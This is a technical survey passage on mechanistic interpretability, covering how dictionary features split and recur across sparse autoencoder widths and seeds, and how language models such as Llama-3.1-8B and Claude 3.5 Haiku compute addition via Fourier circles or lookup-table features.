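Researchers trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, from 768 to 98,304 features wide, and tested whether the smaller ones were complete by inserting features from larger ones. Features whose writing directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. One such feature, in the dictionary of 1,536, was for the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 of these features from that dictionary to the dictionary of 768 cut the smaller one's squared error by almost 10%. Features above the threshold mostly made the reconstruction worse when added, because the smaller dictionary already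 had similar ones. Replacing those similar features with the ones from the larger dictionary usually lowered L0, the number of features active at once. Some of the larger dictionary's features had several counterparts in the smaller one, which composition would produce but simple splitting would not.

Leask and colleagues used the second autoencoder, the one that broke up the Einstein feature, to test whether features are indivisible. It described each of 49,152 writing directions with about four of its own 2,304 features, many of which resembled features in ordinary small dictionaries. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time. But the decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the writing directions. Shi and colleagues add that the decomposition concerns only the dictionary's weights, since no one tested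 whether GPT-2 uses the parts. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

Even among dictionaries of the same size, the features may depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Just 30% of the features were shared. Top-k autoencoders varied more between seeds than those with ReLU and an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. Leask and colleagues, by contrast, found counterparts for 94% of the features between two GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size. Their dictionaries were far smaller and used a sparsity penalty instead of Top-k, so the results needn't conflict. Both studies examined sparse autoencoders, and transcoders may behave differently.

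Low overlap between runs is less worrying if the features that change contribute little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one reappears in an independent training run. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of words, but as a group they occupied much the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data, where training recovered a known subspace but divided it into different features each time. This suggests that such a subspace reflects the model itself, even though the individual features are an arbitrary choice of axes within it.

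### The case for atoms

Peng and colleagues argue that smallest units may still exist, and that if they do, we should expect much of the disagreement between dictionaries. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every representation is exactly a sum of at most K of the model's M concepts, or *atoms*. They also assume that the atoms' directions are distinct enough that no two combinations of up to K atoms give the same vector. Finally, they assume that the inputs are rich enough that every set of K atoms occurs together, with strengths that vary freely rather than in a few fixed proportions.

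Under these assumptions, they prove a uniqueness theorem. No dictionary with similarly distinct directions, however wide, can describe every representation exactly while always using fewer than K active features. A dictionary with fewer than M features can do so only by sometimes using at least 2K active features. A dictionary with the same M and K must consist of the atoms themselves.

The theorem depends on feature strengths varying freely, as colored shapes illustrate. If "blue" and "square" always occur at strength 1, nine combined features such as "blue square" can describe every input exactly with one active feature, and the theorem doesn't apply. But if an input can be strongly blue and faintly square, a single "blue square" direction has the wrong proportions for it, and a fixed set of combined features can't cover every case.

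A real dictionary is probably much smaller than M and only approximates the activations. The *recovery principle* deals with this case. Consider a dictionary of m features that may use K at a time and whose error is close to the lowest possible. An atom is sure to have a match in it if

p ≥ C × T(m)

Here p is the share of inputs on which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares over all atoms outside the m most common, and C is a constant. Widening the dictionary shrinks T(m), so the guaranteed list keeps every atom it had and adds rarer ones. Peng and colleagues compare this to building a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day could coin one word for the pair, but would then need another word to subtract the sidewalk when describing a lone tree. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better.

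If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only as the square root of the dictionary width. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

The principle also extends to hierarchies, where a wide enough dictionary should contain features that match both "animal" and "dog". Dorrell's condition seems to contradict this because the two theories assume different losses. Under an L1 penalty, every activation adds to the loss. In Peng and colleagues' version, up to K features can be active without penalty, so turning off the animal feature on dogs doesn't lower the loss as long as K covers all the concepts present. If K is too small, turning it off makes room for another concept, and absorption again reduces the loss. That may be why Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Top-k dictionaries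 too.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on gemini-embedding-2 and on llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which also turns texts into single vectors. They trained Top-k dictionaries of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 features, on 90 million texts. If common atoms persist, many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 73% of the writing directions for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger dictionaries. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 60% and 66%. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, in line with the theory.

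Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the atoms that are common in both. The researchers trained one dictionary on datasets built from Wikipedia and another on the remaining datasets, then trained two more on the two parts of a random split of the datasets. Between dictionaries trained on different data, 26–59% of features matched. For principal components fitted to the same data, the share was at most 15% and typically about 1%, so similarity between the datasets alone doesn't explain the overlap.

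The prediction about hierarchies is the most surprising, because it implies that a broad feature lost to splitting should return in an even wider dictionary. Peng and colleagues looked at features for places, biological species and the first letters of a text. At every level of the hierarchy, dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 features matched the known categories best on average. For some categories, the broad feature disappeared and then came back as the dictionary grew. The table shows how often the best feature for the prefix "a" in the Gemini dictionaries was active on inputs with each of four longer prefixes.

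| Dictionary width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of those inputs in place of the "a" feature, and each also contributed part of the "a" direction. In the widest dictionary, the features for longer prefixes remained, but the "a" feature was again active on nearly all of those inputs.

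However, the number of active features also rose, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the two largest. When the researchers allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. Splitting of this kind may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active features, and a researcher who widens a dictionary while holding L0 fixed could keep producing it. This casts some doubt on the evidence from GPT-2. The widest of Leask and colleagues' eight dictionaries was 128 times as wide as the narrowest, but L0 stayed between 35 and 44. If Peng and colleagues are right, the Einstein feature could be a compound that a wide dictionary with a higher L0 would separate into its parts.

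The sparsity has to be about right, though, and no one knows K for a real model. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which too low an L0 mixed correlated concepts and too high an L0 produced a different kind of mixture. The researchers who ran them concluded that many common dictionaries set L0 too low.

The 70% figure is also not a reliable count of atoms. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. An absorbing feature that writes "dog" and "animal" in equal parts has a cosine of 0.71 with a pure dog feature, so it would count as the same feature. Persistence shows that similar directions recur across dictionaries, but not that these directions are pure or indivisible. Both models are also text-embedding models, so the result provides little direct evidence about the activations that circuit tracing tries to explain. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as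 a natural next test.

### Keeping several levels at once

Another response is to change the training so that broad features survive in a wide dictionary. The *Matryoshka sparse autoencoder*, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in a fixed order and divides them into nested groups: say the first thousand, the first four thousand, and all of them. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without help from later features. If x̂_l is the part that the features added at level l contribute, the loss is

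loss = ‖x − x̂_1‖² + ‖x − (x̂_1 + x̂_2)‖² + …

If "animal" is in the smallest group and "dog" is in a later one, an animal feature that did not activate on dogs would make the smallest group reconstruct dogs badly, which would raise the first loss term. This penalty counteracts the pressure towards absorption without limiting how narrow the later features can be.

A Matryoshka dictionary doesn't record which narrow feature belongs to which broad one. Researchers usually work this out afterwards by checking whether the narrow feature is active only when the broad one is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this check fails. One feature responded mainly to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", but it was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it passed the check as the parent of a feature for those two words. The paper therefore also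 requires both features' writing directions to point towards the narrow concept, as located by a separate linear classifier.

The *Tree sparse autoencoder* builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each feature in a later layer of the tree may have a parent in an earlier layer, in which case it can be active only when its parent is. The loss is the same kind of sum over levels. The training procedure periodically reassigns features that have stopped being active to parents that are often active or leave large errors.

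Cao and colleagues compared these designs with an ordinary Top-k autoencoder on GPT-2 small, using 24,000 features and L0 values from 32 to 80. The Matryoshka and Tree versions both had less splitting and absorption than Top-k, and substantially less composition, with Matryoshka having slightly less composition than Tree. The Tree version reconstructed the activations best and produced many more parent-child pairs that met both requirements. Its child features mostly covered different cases, since features with the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time.

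Many features in the rigid tree are never active, and some of its pairs still fail the stricter test. Matching pursuit, a method designed with hierarchies in mind, gave the best reconstruction in the comparison but had more splitting and absorption than plain Top-k, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee cleaner features. Shi and colleagues also caution that a Matryoshka autoencoder's nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance. Finding "animal" above "dog" in such a dictionary is therefore not evidence that the model computes with both levels.

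## Addition by rotation on circles

A neural network can add in the way a dial does if it places each number on a circle. On a circle of period T, the number n sits at the point

(cos(wn), sin(wn)), with w = 2π/T

Adding 1 to a number always turns its point on the circle through the same angle w, and numbers that differ by T share a point. This encoding is a *Fourier component* of period T (papers often call it a Fourier feature). A component of period 10 gives the last digit of a number, and one of period 2 shows only whether the number is odd or even. To add by rotation, the network must compute the point for a + b from the points for a and b.

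### Small networks that add on a clock

The first detailed account of such a mechanism came from studies of small networks trained on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer unseen pairs correctly too, a delayed jump known as *grokking*.

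The trained network starts from cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), which its embeddings supply. The attention and MLP layers then combine them according to the standard angle-addition formulas:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Together, these turn the point for a through the angle that belongs to b. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by how close its point is to the result:

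cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this last step is a weighted sum, which the output matrix can compute. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The middle step is harder because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which a purely linear layer can't do.

A single circle barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. If w = 2π × 14/113, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with w = 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer that is 8 too high gets about 1.4, because it scores lower on the other four circles.

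Nanda and colleagues checked this against the weights. A sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with this sum lowered the test loss. Ablating the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved performance.

However, finding circles in the embeddings isn't enough to identify the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found a second method. A standard one-layer transformer used the method above, which they call the *clock*. When they held the attention pattern constant, the network still placed numbers on circles but averaged the two points instead. The midpoint is

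cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Every pair with the same sum has its midpoint on the same line through the center, so the network only has to work out which slice of the disk the midpoint is in. This is the *pizza* method. It needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, where the clock needs products. Its score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

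The extra factor makes the method unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the center, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles with different spacings compensates for this. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the pizza network was right on 32.8% of pairs. With three circles, it was right on 91.4%, and the clock network was right on 100%.

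Zhong and colleagues also used the extra factor to tell the methods apart. When they isolated one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the first network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The number of circles also differs between architectures. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the number of frequencies learned is about half the modulus in one-layer MLPs and far smaller in one-layer transformers.

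*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime also add on a clock, though the analyst's choice of coordinates can hide this. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one well-chosen number, and multiplying numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 is 3⁶, which is 1. The embeddings become sparse when the numbers are arranged by exponent. Under the wrong kind of Fourier transform, the networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a much messier algorithm.

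### Circles in pretrained language models

Ordinary addition has no modulus, so it is less obvious why a language model would use circles for 36 + 59. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of numbers up to 260, and it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. Given "Put together 15 and 93", some layers used waves with long periods to raise the scores of all numbers near 108. Others used waves with short periods to raise the scores of numbers with the right remainder. For example, one MLP layer raised the scores of even numbers. The sum of the five strongest waves in the final scores peaked at 108.

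Long periods alone would give an imprecise answer. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 has fallen only to 0.9999 at 109, so a little noise could make the model choose the wrong number. A wave of period 2 drops from 1 to −1 over the same step, but it can't distinguish 108 from 8. Together, long and short periods provide the approximate size and the exact number.

Zhou and colleagues found no such components when they trained the same network on addition from scratch, and its accuracy was lower. Giving it the number embeddings of a pretrained model raised its accuracy on unseen sums to 100%. The circles therefore seem to come from training on ordinary text rather than from training on addition.

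Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They describe the representation of a number as a *helix*, a shape that goes round while it rises. In their version, one straight line is combined with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

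The matrix C gives each of the nine bracketed entries a direction in the residual stream. To test whether the model uses this shape, the researchers patched the fitted helix for one number into a prompt containing another and measured how much the score of the corresponding answer rose. In GPT-J, the score rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the real activation, 6.13 with the first nine principal components and 3.09 with a polynomial with equally many terms. The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so models probably represent more about numbers than the helix captures.

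In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Most of this computation happens in the MLP layers. In the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that attention computed most of the remainders and the MLP layers mainly approximated the size of the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models they studied use the clock method. But they could not isolate the step that multiplies the sines and cosines, and a helix for a + b doesn't show whether the model produced it by the clock method or the pizza method. The helix also explained less of the computation in Llama, perhaps because of its gated MLP layers.

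A periodic pattern in the embeddings may not be usable. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of language model they examined, in older word embeddings and in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for the last digit with a transformer's embeddings. It scored at chance with those of an LSTM (an older recurrent design) trained on the same text, even though the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger.

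The peak measures only how far apart the averages for the ten last digits are. Suppose an embedding is a single number, A times the last digit plus B times the number of whole tens. The size of the peak depends only on A. If A is 1 and B is 0.001, numbers with the same last digit form a tight cluster. If B is 3 instead, 9 and 16 both have the embedding 9, so numbers with different last digits overlap, but the peak is the same size.

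Fu and colleagues varied the training data to see where usable circles come from. When they replaced the numbers in each text with those from another text, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29, so the words around a number matter a lot. The score also fell when they kept numbers from appearing near one another. Models trained only on addition developed usable circles for 2, 5 and 10 when the numbers were long enough to span several tokens. Each token in these models holds up to three digits, so the model must compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000. With single-token numbers, the results depended on the random seed and the training algorithm. In base 15, the useful periods were 3, 5 and 15, which suggests that the number system determines them.

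### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues studied the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. They gave Llama-3.1-8B plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100, along with questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" They first looked for where the model combines the two inputs.

Their method, *distributed alignment search*, is a form of patching that replaces only part of an activation. It learns a small set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix R, and computes

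h_new = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

Here h_o is the activation on the original prompt and h_c the activation on another prompt. Training adjusts R, but not the model, until the patch acts like a change to a single variable. If the variable is the starting month, patching from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. At the last token of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, patches with 8 to 16 directions worked on 93% to 99% of new prompt pairs about months, weekdays and hours. After that MLP, the success rate for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and patches for the answer worked instead, on 85% to 98% of pairs. Plain addition showed the same pattern, except that the two inputs were harder to separate (62% and 64%).

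The MLP in layer 18 therefore does an important part of the calculation. To find out which of its neurons matter, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's writing direction lay within the subspace for the answer. They chose a cutoff by eye, which left 28 neurons for addition, or about 0.2% of the layer. All the neurons that passed the same test for months, weekdays and hours were among these 28, except one for hours. The table shows accuracy after the researchers set either the 28 neurons or all the others in the layer to zero. For months, weekdays and hours, the numbers are for steps of up to one full cycle.

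| Task | Unchanged | 28 neurons set to zero | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The 86% was obtained with every other layer intact, including those that bring the inputs together and turn the result into a token, so it does not show that 28 neurons can add on their own. The 24% that remains without them is well above chance, so other parts of the model must carry some information about the sum. Still, few interventions on such a small part of a language model affect a whole class of problems this much.

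To identify what the neurons compute, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read the sine and cosine of the sum from the residual stream. The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The 28 neurons fall into six clusters with the same periods. As the sum increases, the activation of a neuron in the period-5 cluster rises and falls every five steps, and the neuron writes in the plane the probes found for period 5. The clusters write in directions at right angles to one another, so their outputs don't interfere.

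The products that rotation needs plausibly come from the layer's gated design, in which each neuron multiplies a gate value by an up-projection value. For questions about hours, one period-5 neuron has a gate that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and an up projection that responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. About 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs this way. The rest use both inputs in both projections, as all 28 do for plain addition.

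The cluster has only six neurons, too few for each of the 25 possible pairs of remainders modulo 5 to have its own, although the neuron with the split inputs looks rather like one entry in a table of cases when viewed alone. Each neuron adds an arrow to the period-5 plane, scaled by its activation, and the combined arrow points roughly at the right remainder. The circle is a property of the group, so someone studying the neurons one at a time could easily miss it.

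### 18 + 4 on several circles

The researchers plotted these arrows for the prompt "four hours after 18:00". On the circle of period 5, each step is 72 degrees, a fifth of a full turn. The number 18 is three steps past a multiple of 5, so it sits at 216 degrees, while 4 sits at 288. Their angles add up to 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22. The other short periods work the same way.

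| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Sum, less full turns | Hours at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even hours |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22 |

In the model, the combined arrows for these four periods pointed in the directions expected for 22. If each circle scores a candidate answer by the cosine of its angle from the result, and all four circles count equally, 22 scores 4 and 12 scores 2. The nearest wrong answer, 21, scores about 1.1. Without the circle of period 2, its score would be much closer to that of 22, at 2.1 compared with 3.

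Feucht and colleagues saw this effect when they ablated the two neurons in the period-2 cluster, one active for odd sums and the other for even sums. On questions about months, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbors.

The four circles can't distinguish 22 from 2, however, because the numbers differ by exactly 20. A circle of period 50 or 100 would separate them, but the neurons with those periods were almost inactive on this prompt. The model presumably gets the rough size of the answer from somewhere else.

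### Adding months as if they were numbers

Earlier research had found that language models arrange the twelve months in a ring, and likewise the seven days of the week. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converting 14 to February, rather than by going halfway round the ring of months. They call this base-10 addition because the periods suit decimal numbers, but the model doesn't work through columns of digits and carry, as people do on paper.

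The two accounts predict different results for sums twelve apart. On a ring of months, 9 and 21 are the same point, September. When the researchers patched the answer subspace from a question about months into a plain addition prompt, the model still distinguished such sums. Patching from "six months after August" made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, whatever the original sum was. This worked for more than 60% of questions, and the patch never made the model more likely to name a month. In the other direction, patching from 6 + 8 into a question about months produced February. For months, the success rate of such patches was about the same as the model's normal accuracy.

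The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. It got every question right when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% when it had to go past December. Rotation on a ring would work the same way for "four months after January" and "four months after November". In many of the wrong answers, the sum was correct but the conversion failed. For example, the model answered "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but patching often revealed the correct intermediate sum, 30.

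The researchers looked for the rings directly and found one at the token for the starting month or day throughout the model. At the last token, where the addition takes place, they couldn't reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the inputs. The model may use the ring of months to produce the final word, but it doesn't add on that ring. A shape in a representation can therefore suggest an algorithm that the model doesn't use, even when the shape seems well suited to the task.

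Neural networks may fairly often use one adder for several kinds of input. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on modular sums in which letters could stand for numbers, such as b + 19 after b = 17. Attention looked up the letter's value, and the same MLP then did the addition whether the prompt contained a letter or a number.

The evidence from Llama is weaker for weekdays. The patching results made sense only if Monday counted as 5, but the steering experiments worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues suggest that weekdays have no standard numbering and don't claim to know how the model numbers them. They are more confident that the same neurons are involved, since ablating them reduced accuracy on weekdays from 92% to 41%.

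In the steering experiments, the researchers used the probes trained on plain addition to set the sum to a chosen value. On average, the model then gave the matching month, weekday or hour, but only when the researchers moved the points to ten times their normal distance from the center. Even then, results varied between prompts. Steering worked easily on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". The circles at layer 18 evidently influence the answer but don't fully determine it.

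The list of neurons is probably incomplete too. With only the 28 active in layer 18, most of the additional errors occurred when both numbers were large, so the cutoff may have excluded neurons with long periods. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model converts 14 to February, and they didn't test subtraction or questions about the distance between two dates.

All of these experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, so it is also unclear how far the findings extend to other models. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, provide some indirect evidence from multiplication. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 93% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. We would expect this if the model tracks parity separately from the exact digit. Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B showed no such pattern, but they were also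 much less accurate at multiplication, so they may have been guessing too often for it to appear.

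## Addition as a lookup table

Researchers studying circles started with a shape in the model's activations and then looked for the neurons that use it. Training a transcoder instead divides a layer's computation into features without assuming anything about numbers, and researchers then work out what each feature does. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition this way in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found many narrow rules rather than a mechanism that works like a dial. Some of these rules resemble entries in the addition table that children memorize.

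### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=", features represent each number's exact value, last digit and rough size, and three paths lead from them to the answer. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a *lookup-table feature*, which handles one specific case of the computation, here 6 + 9. That feature feeds another for sums ending in 5. On the roughest path, a lookup-table feature for "about 36 plus about 60" feeds a feature for sums near 92. The third path has intermediate precision. The paths join at features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

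None of these paths carries a 1. The last digit limits the answer to numbers ending in 5, and 95 is closer to 92 than 85 or 105 is. The estimate would have to be off by at least 5 to select the wrong number. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. But the graph for that longer prompt contained the same kinds of features.

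The labels for these features come mainly from grid plots. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign. They plotted each feature's results on a square grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. For sums in this range, the plot shows every case in which the feature is active. The table lists the patterns some of these features would make if they matched their labels exactly.

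| Feature | Pattern on the grid | Active on how many of the 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Second number ends in 9 | parallel stripes, ten apart | 1,000 |
| 6 + 9 in the last digits | dots, ten apart in both directions | 100 (200 if order doesn't matter) |
| Sum ends in 5 | diagonal lines, ten apart | 1,000 |
| Sum ends in 95 | two diagonal lines | 100 |
| About 36 plus about 60 | one patch | depends on the precision |
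| Sum near 92 | one diagonal band | depends on the precision |

Some of the less important features were roughly periodic and hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that these may be side effects of the periodic way the model represents numbers.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of groups of features and observed the effect on the rest. Reversing the features for a final 6 or a final 9 suppressed the last-digit path and left the rough-size path mostly intact, and reversing the features for rough size did the opposite. When they reversed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a final 9 should then give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. They warn against reading much into such numbers. Reversing the 6 + 9 feature itself spread the model's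 answer over a range of about five numbers.

Since one graph covers only one sum, the researchers examined the fixed connections between all features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts. Most of these connections made sense given the grid plots. Features for a single number fed lookup-table features, which fed features for the sum. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the last few layers.

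### Why a transcoder needs table entries

The lookup-table features may owe their shape partly to the way a transcoder works. A feature adds up its inputs and applies one threshold. Suppose attention has brought one contribution from each number to the equals sign, so that the feature's value before the threshold is p(a) + q(b), with its offset included in q. Then, for example,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

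A feature for sums of 5 has to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, even though neither sums to 5. Therefore, no feature can compute a sum directly from two numbers. A feature for a single pair of digits avoids this problem and can serve as an intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues call this the *parallelogram constraint*, and they think it applies to the model's neurons as well as to the transcoder.

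Gated neurons like those in Llama can avoid this limit because they multiply two such sums. Suppose a neuron's gate takes the values 1, 1, 3 and −1 on 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, and its up projection takes the values 1, 1, −1 and 3. Both sets of values satisfy the equation above. But with ReLU on the gate, the products are 1, 1, −3 and 0, so the neuron's activation is positive only when the sum is 5. A transcoder trained on such a layer might need several table entries and a further layer to do what this neuron does in one step.

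### Sums without a plus sign

The 6 + 9 feature is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a list of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, it was active where a measurement that began at minute 6 should end at minute 45. In a bibliography, it was active before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

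A lookup can also supply an intermediate result. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote 9 by default. Here they also feed features that account for the multiplication, and the model correctly continues with 27.

The model evidently uses the same adder in many contexts, but this doesn't show that the adder is a lookup table, since Llama-3.1-8B similarly reuses its circular representations for months, weekdays and hours.

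### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already found similar rules in neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They studied the four basic arithmetic operations in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used patching to show that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, these parts alone recovered 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer.

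Within those layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers, a method that Ameisen and colleagues later adapted for features. Many neurons followed a recognizable rule, or *heuristic*. One was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and promoted numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when one of the numbers fell in a certain range. Neurons that depended on both numbers could promote plausible answers directly, while those that depended on only one often supplied information to later layers.

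The researchers then sorted the neurons automatically, assigning a neuron to a heuristic if the prompts that most strongly activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts the heuristic covers. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic. The threshold is fairly lenient, and the researchers listed the heuristics after looking at the neurons. They acknowledge that the categories reflect what people find recognizable.

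Ablating all the neurons for one type of heuristic reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points. For most types, the damage was greater on prompts that the heuristic covers than on other prompts. In another test, ablating neurons whose heuristics matched a particular prompt did far more harm than ablating equally many neurons with unrelated heuristics. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even early in training. The model had acquired its heuristics gradually, rather than suddenly as in grokking, and there was no sign that they had replaced a different method.

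Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorize individual sums. They regard the Fourier components that Zhou and colleagues found as one part of a broader mechanism. But the two descriptions overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers is both a heuristic and a Fourier component of period 2, and a neuron that responds to a broad range of results could be one peak of a wave with a long period.

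### Comparing the table with the circles

Both accounts describe working adders, so we need other grounds for preferring one, and the most obvious is length. A complete addition table for numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. Combining rough sizes with last digits shortens it. In an idealized version, the rough path could sort each number into one of 20 bands, each five numbers wide. The sum of two bands covers nine consecutive values, at most one of which has the right last digit, so 400 entries for rough sizes and 100 for last digits are enough. Rotation is shorter still, because each circle needs the same four products whatever the numbers are, and Llama uses only six circles.

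In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic accept that the lookup table is an accurate description of addition "in some sense", but write that it "misses key structure in the model, and is highly inefficient". They think transcoders "shatter" a computation into very small pieces, so a dictionary that captured everything a model does might need an astronomical number of features and many more parameters than the model itself.

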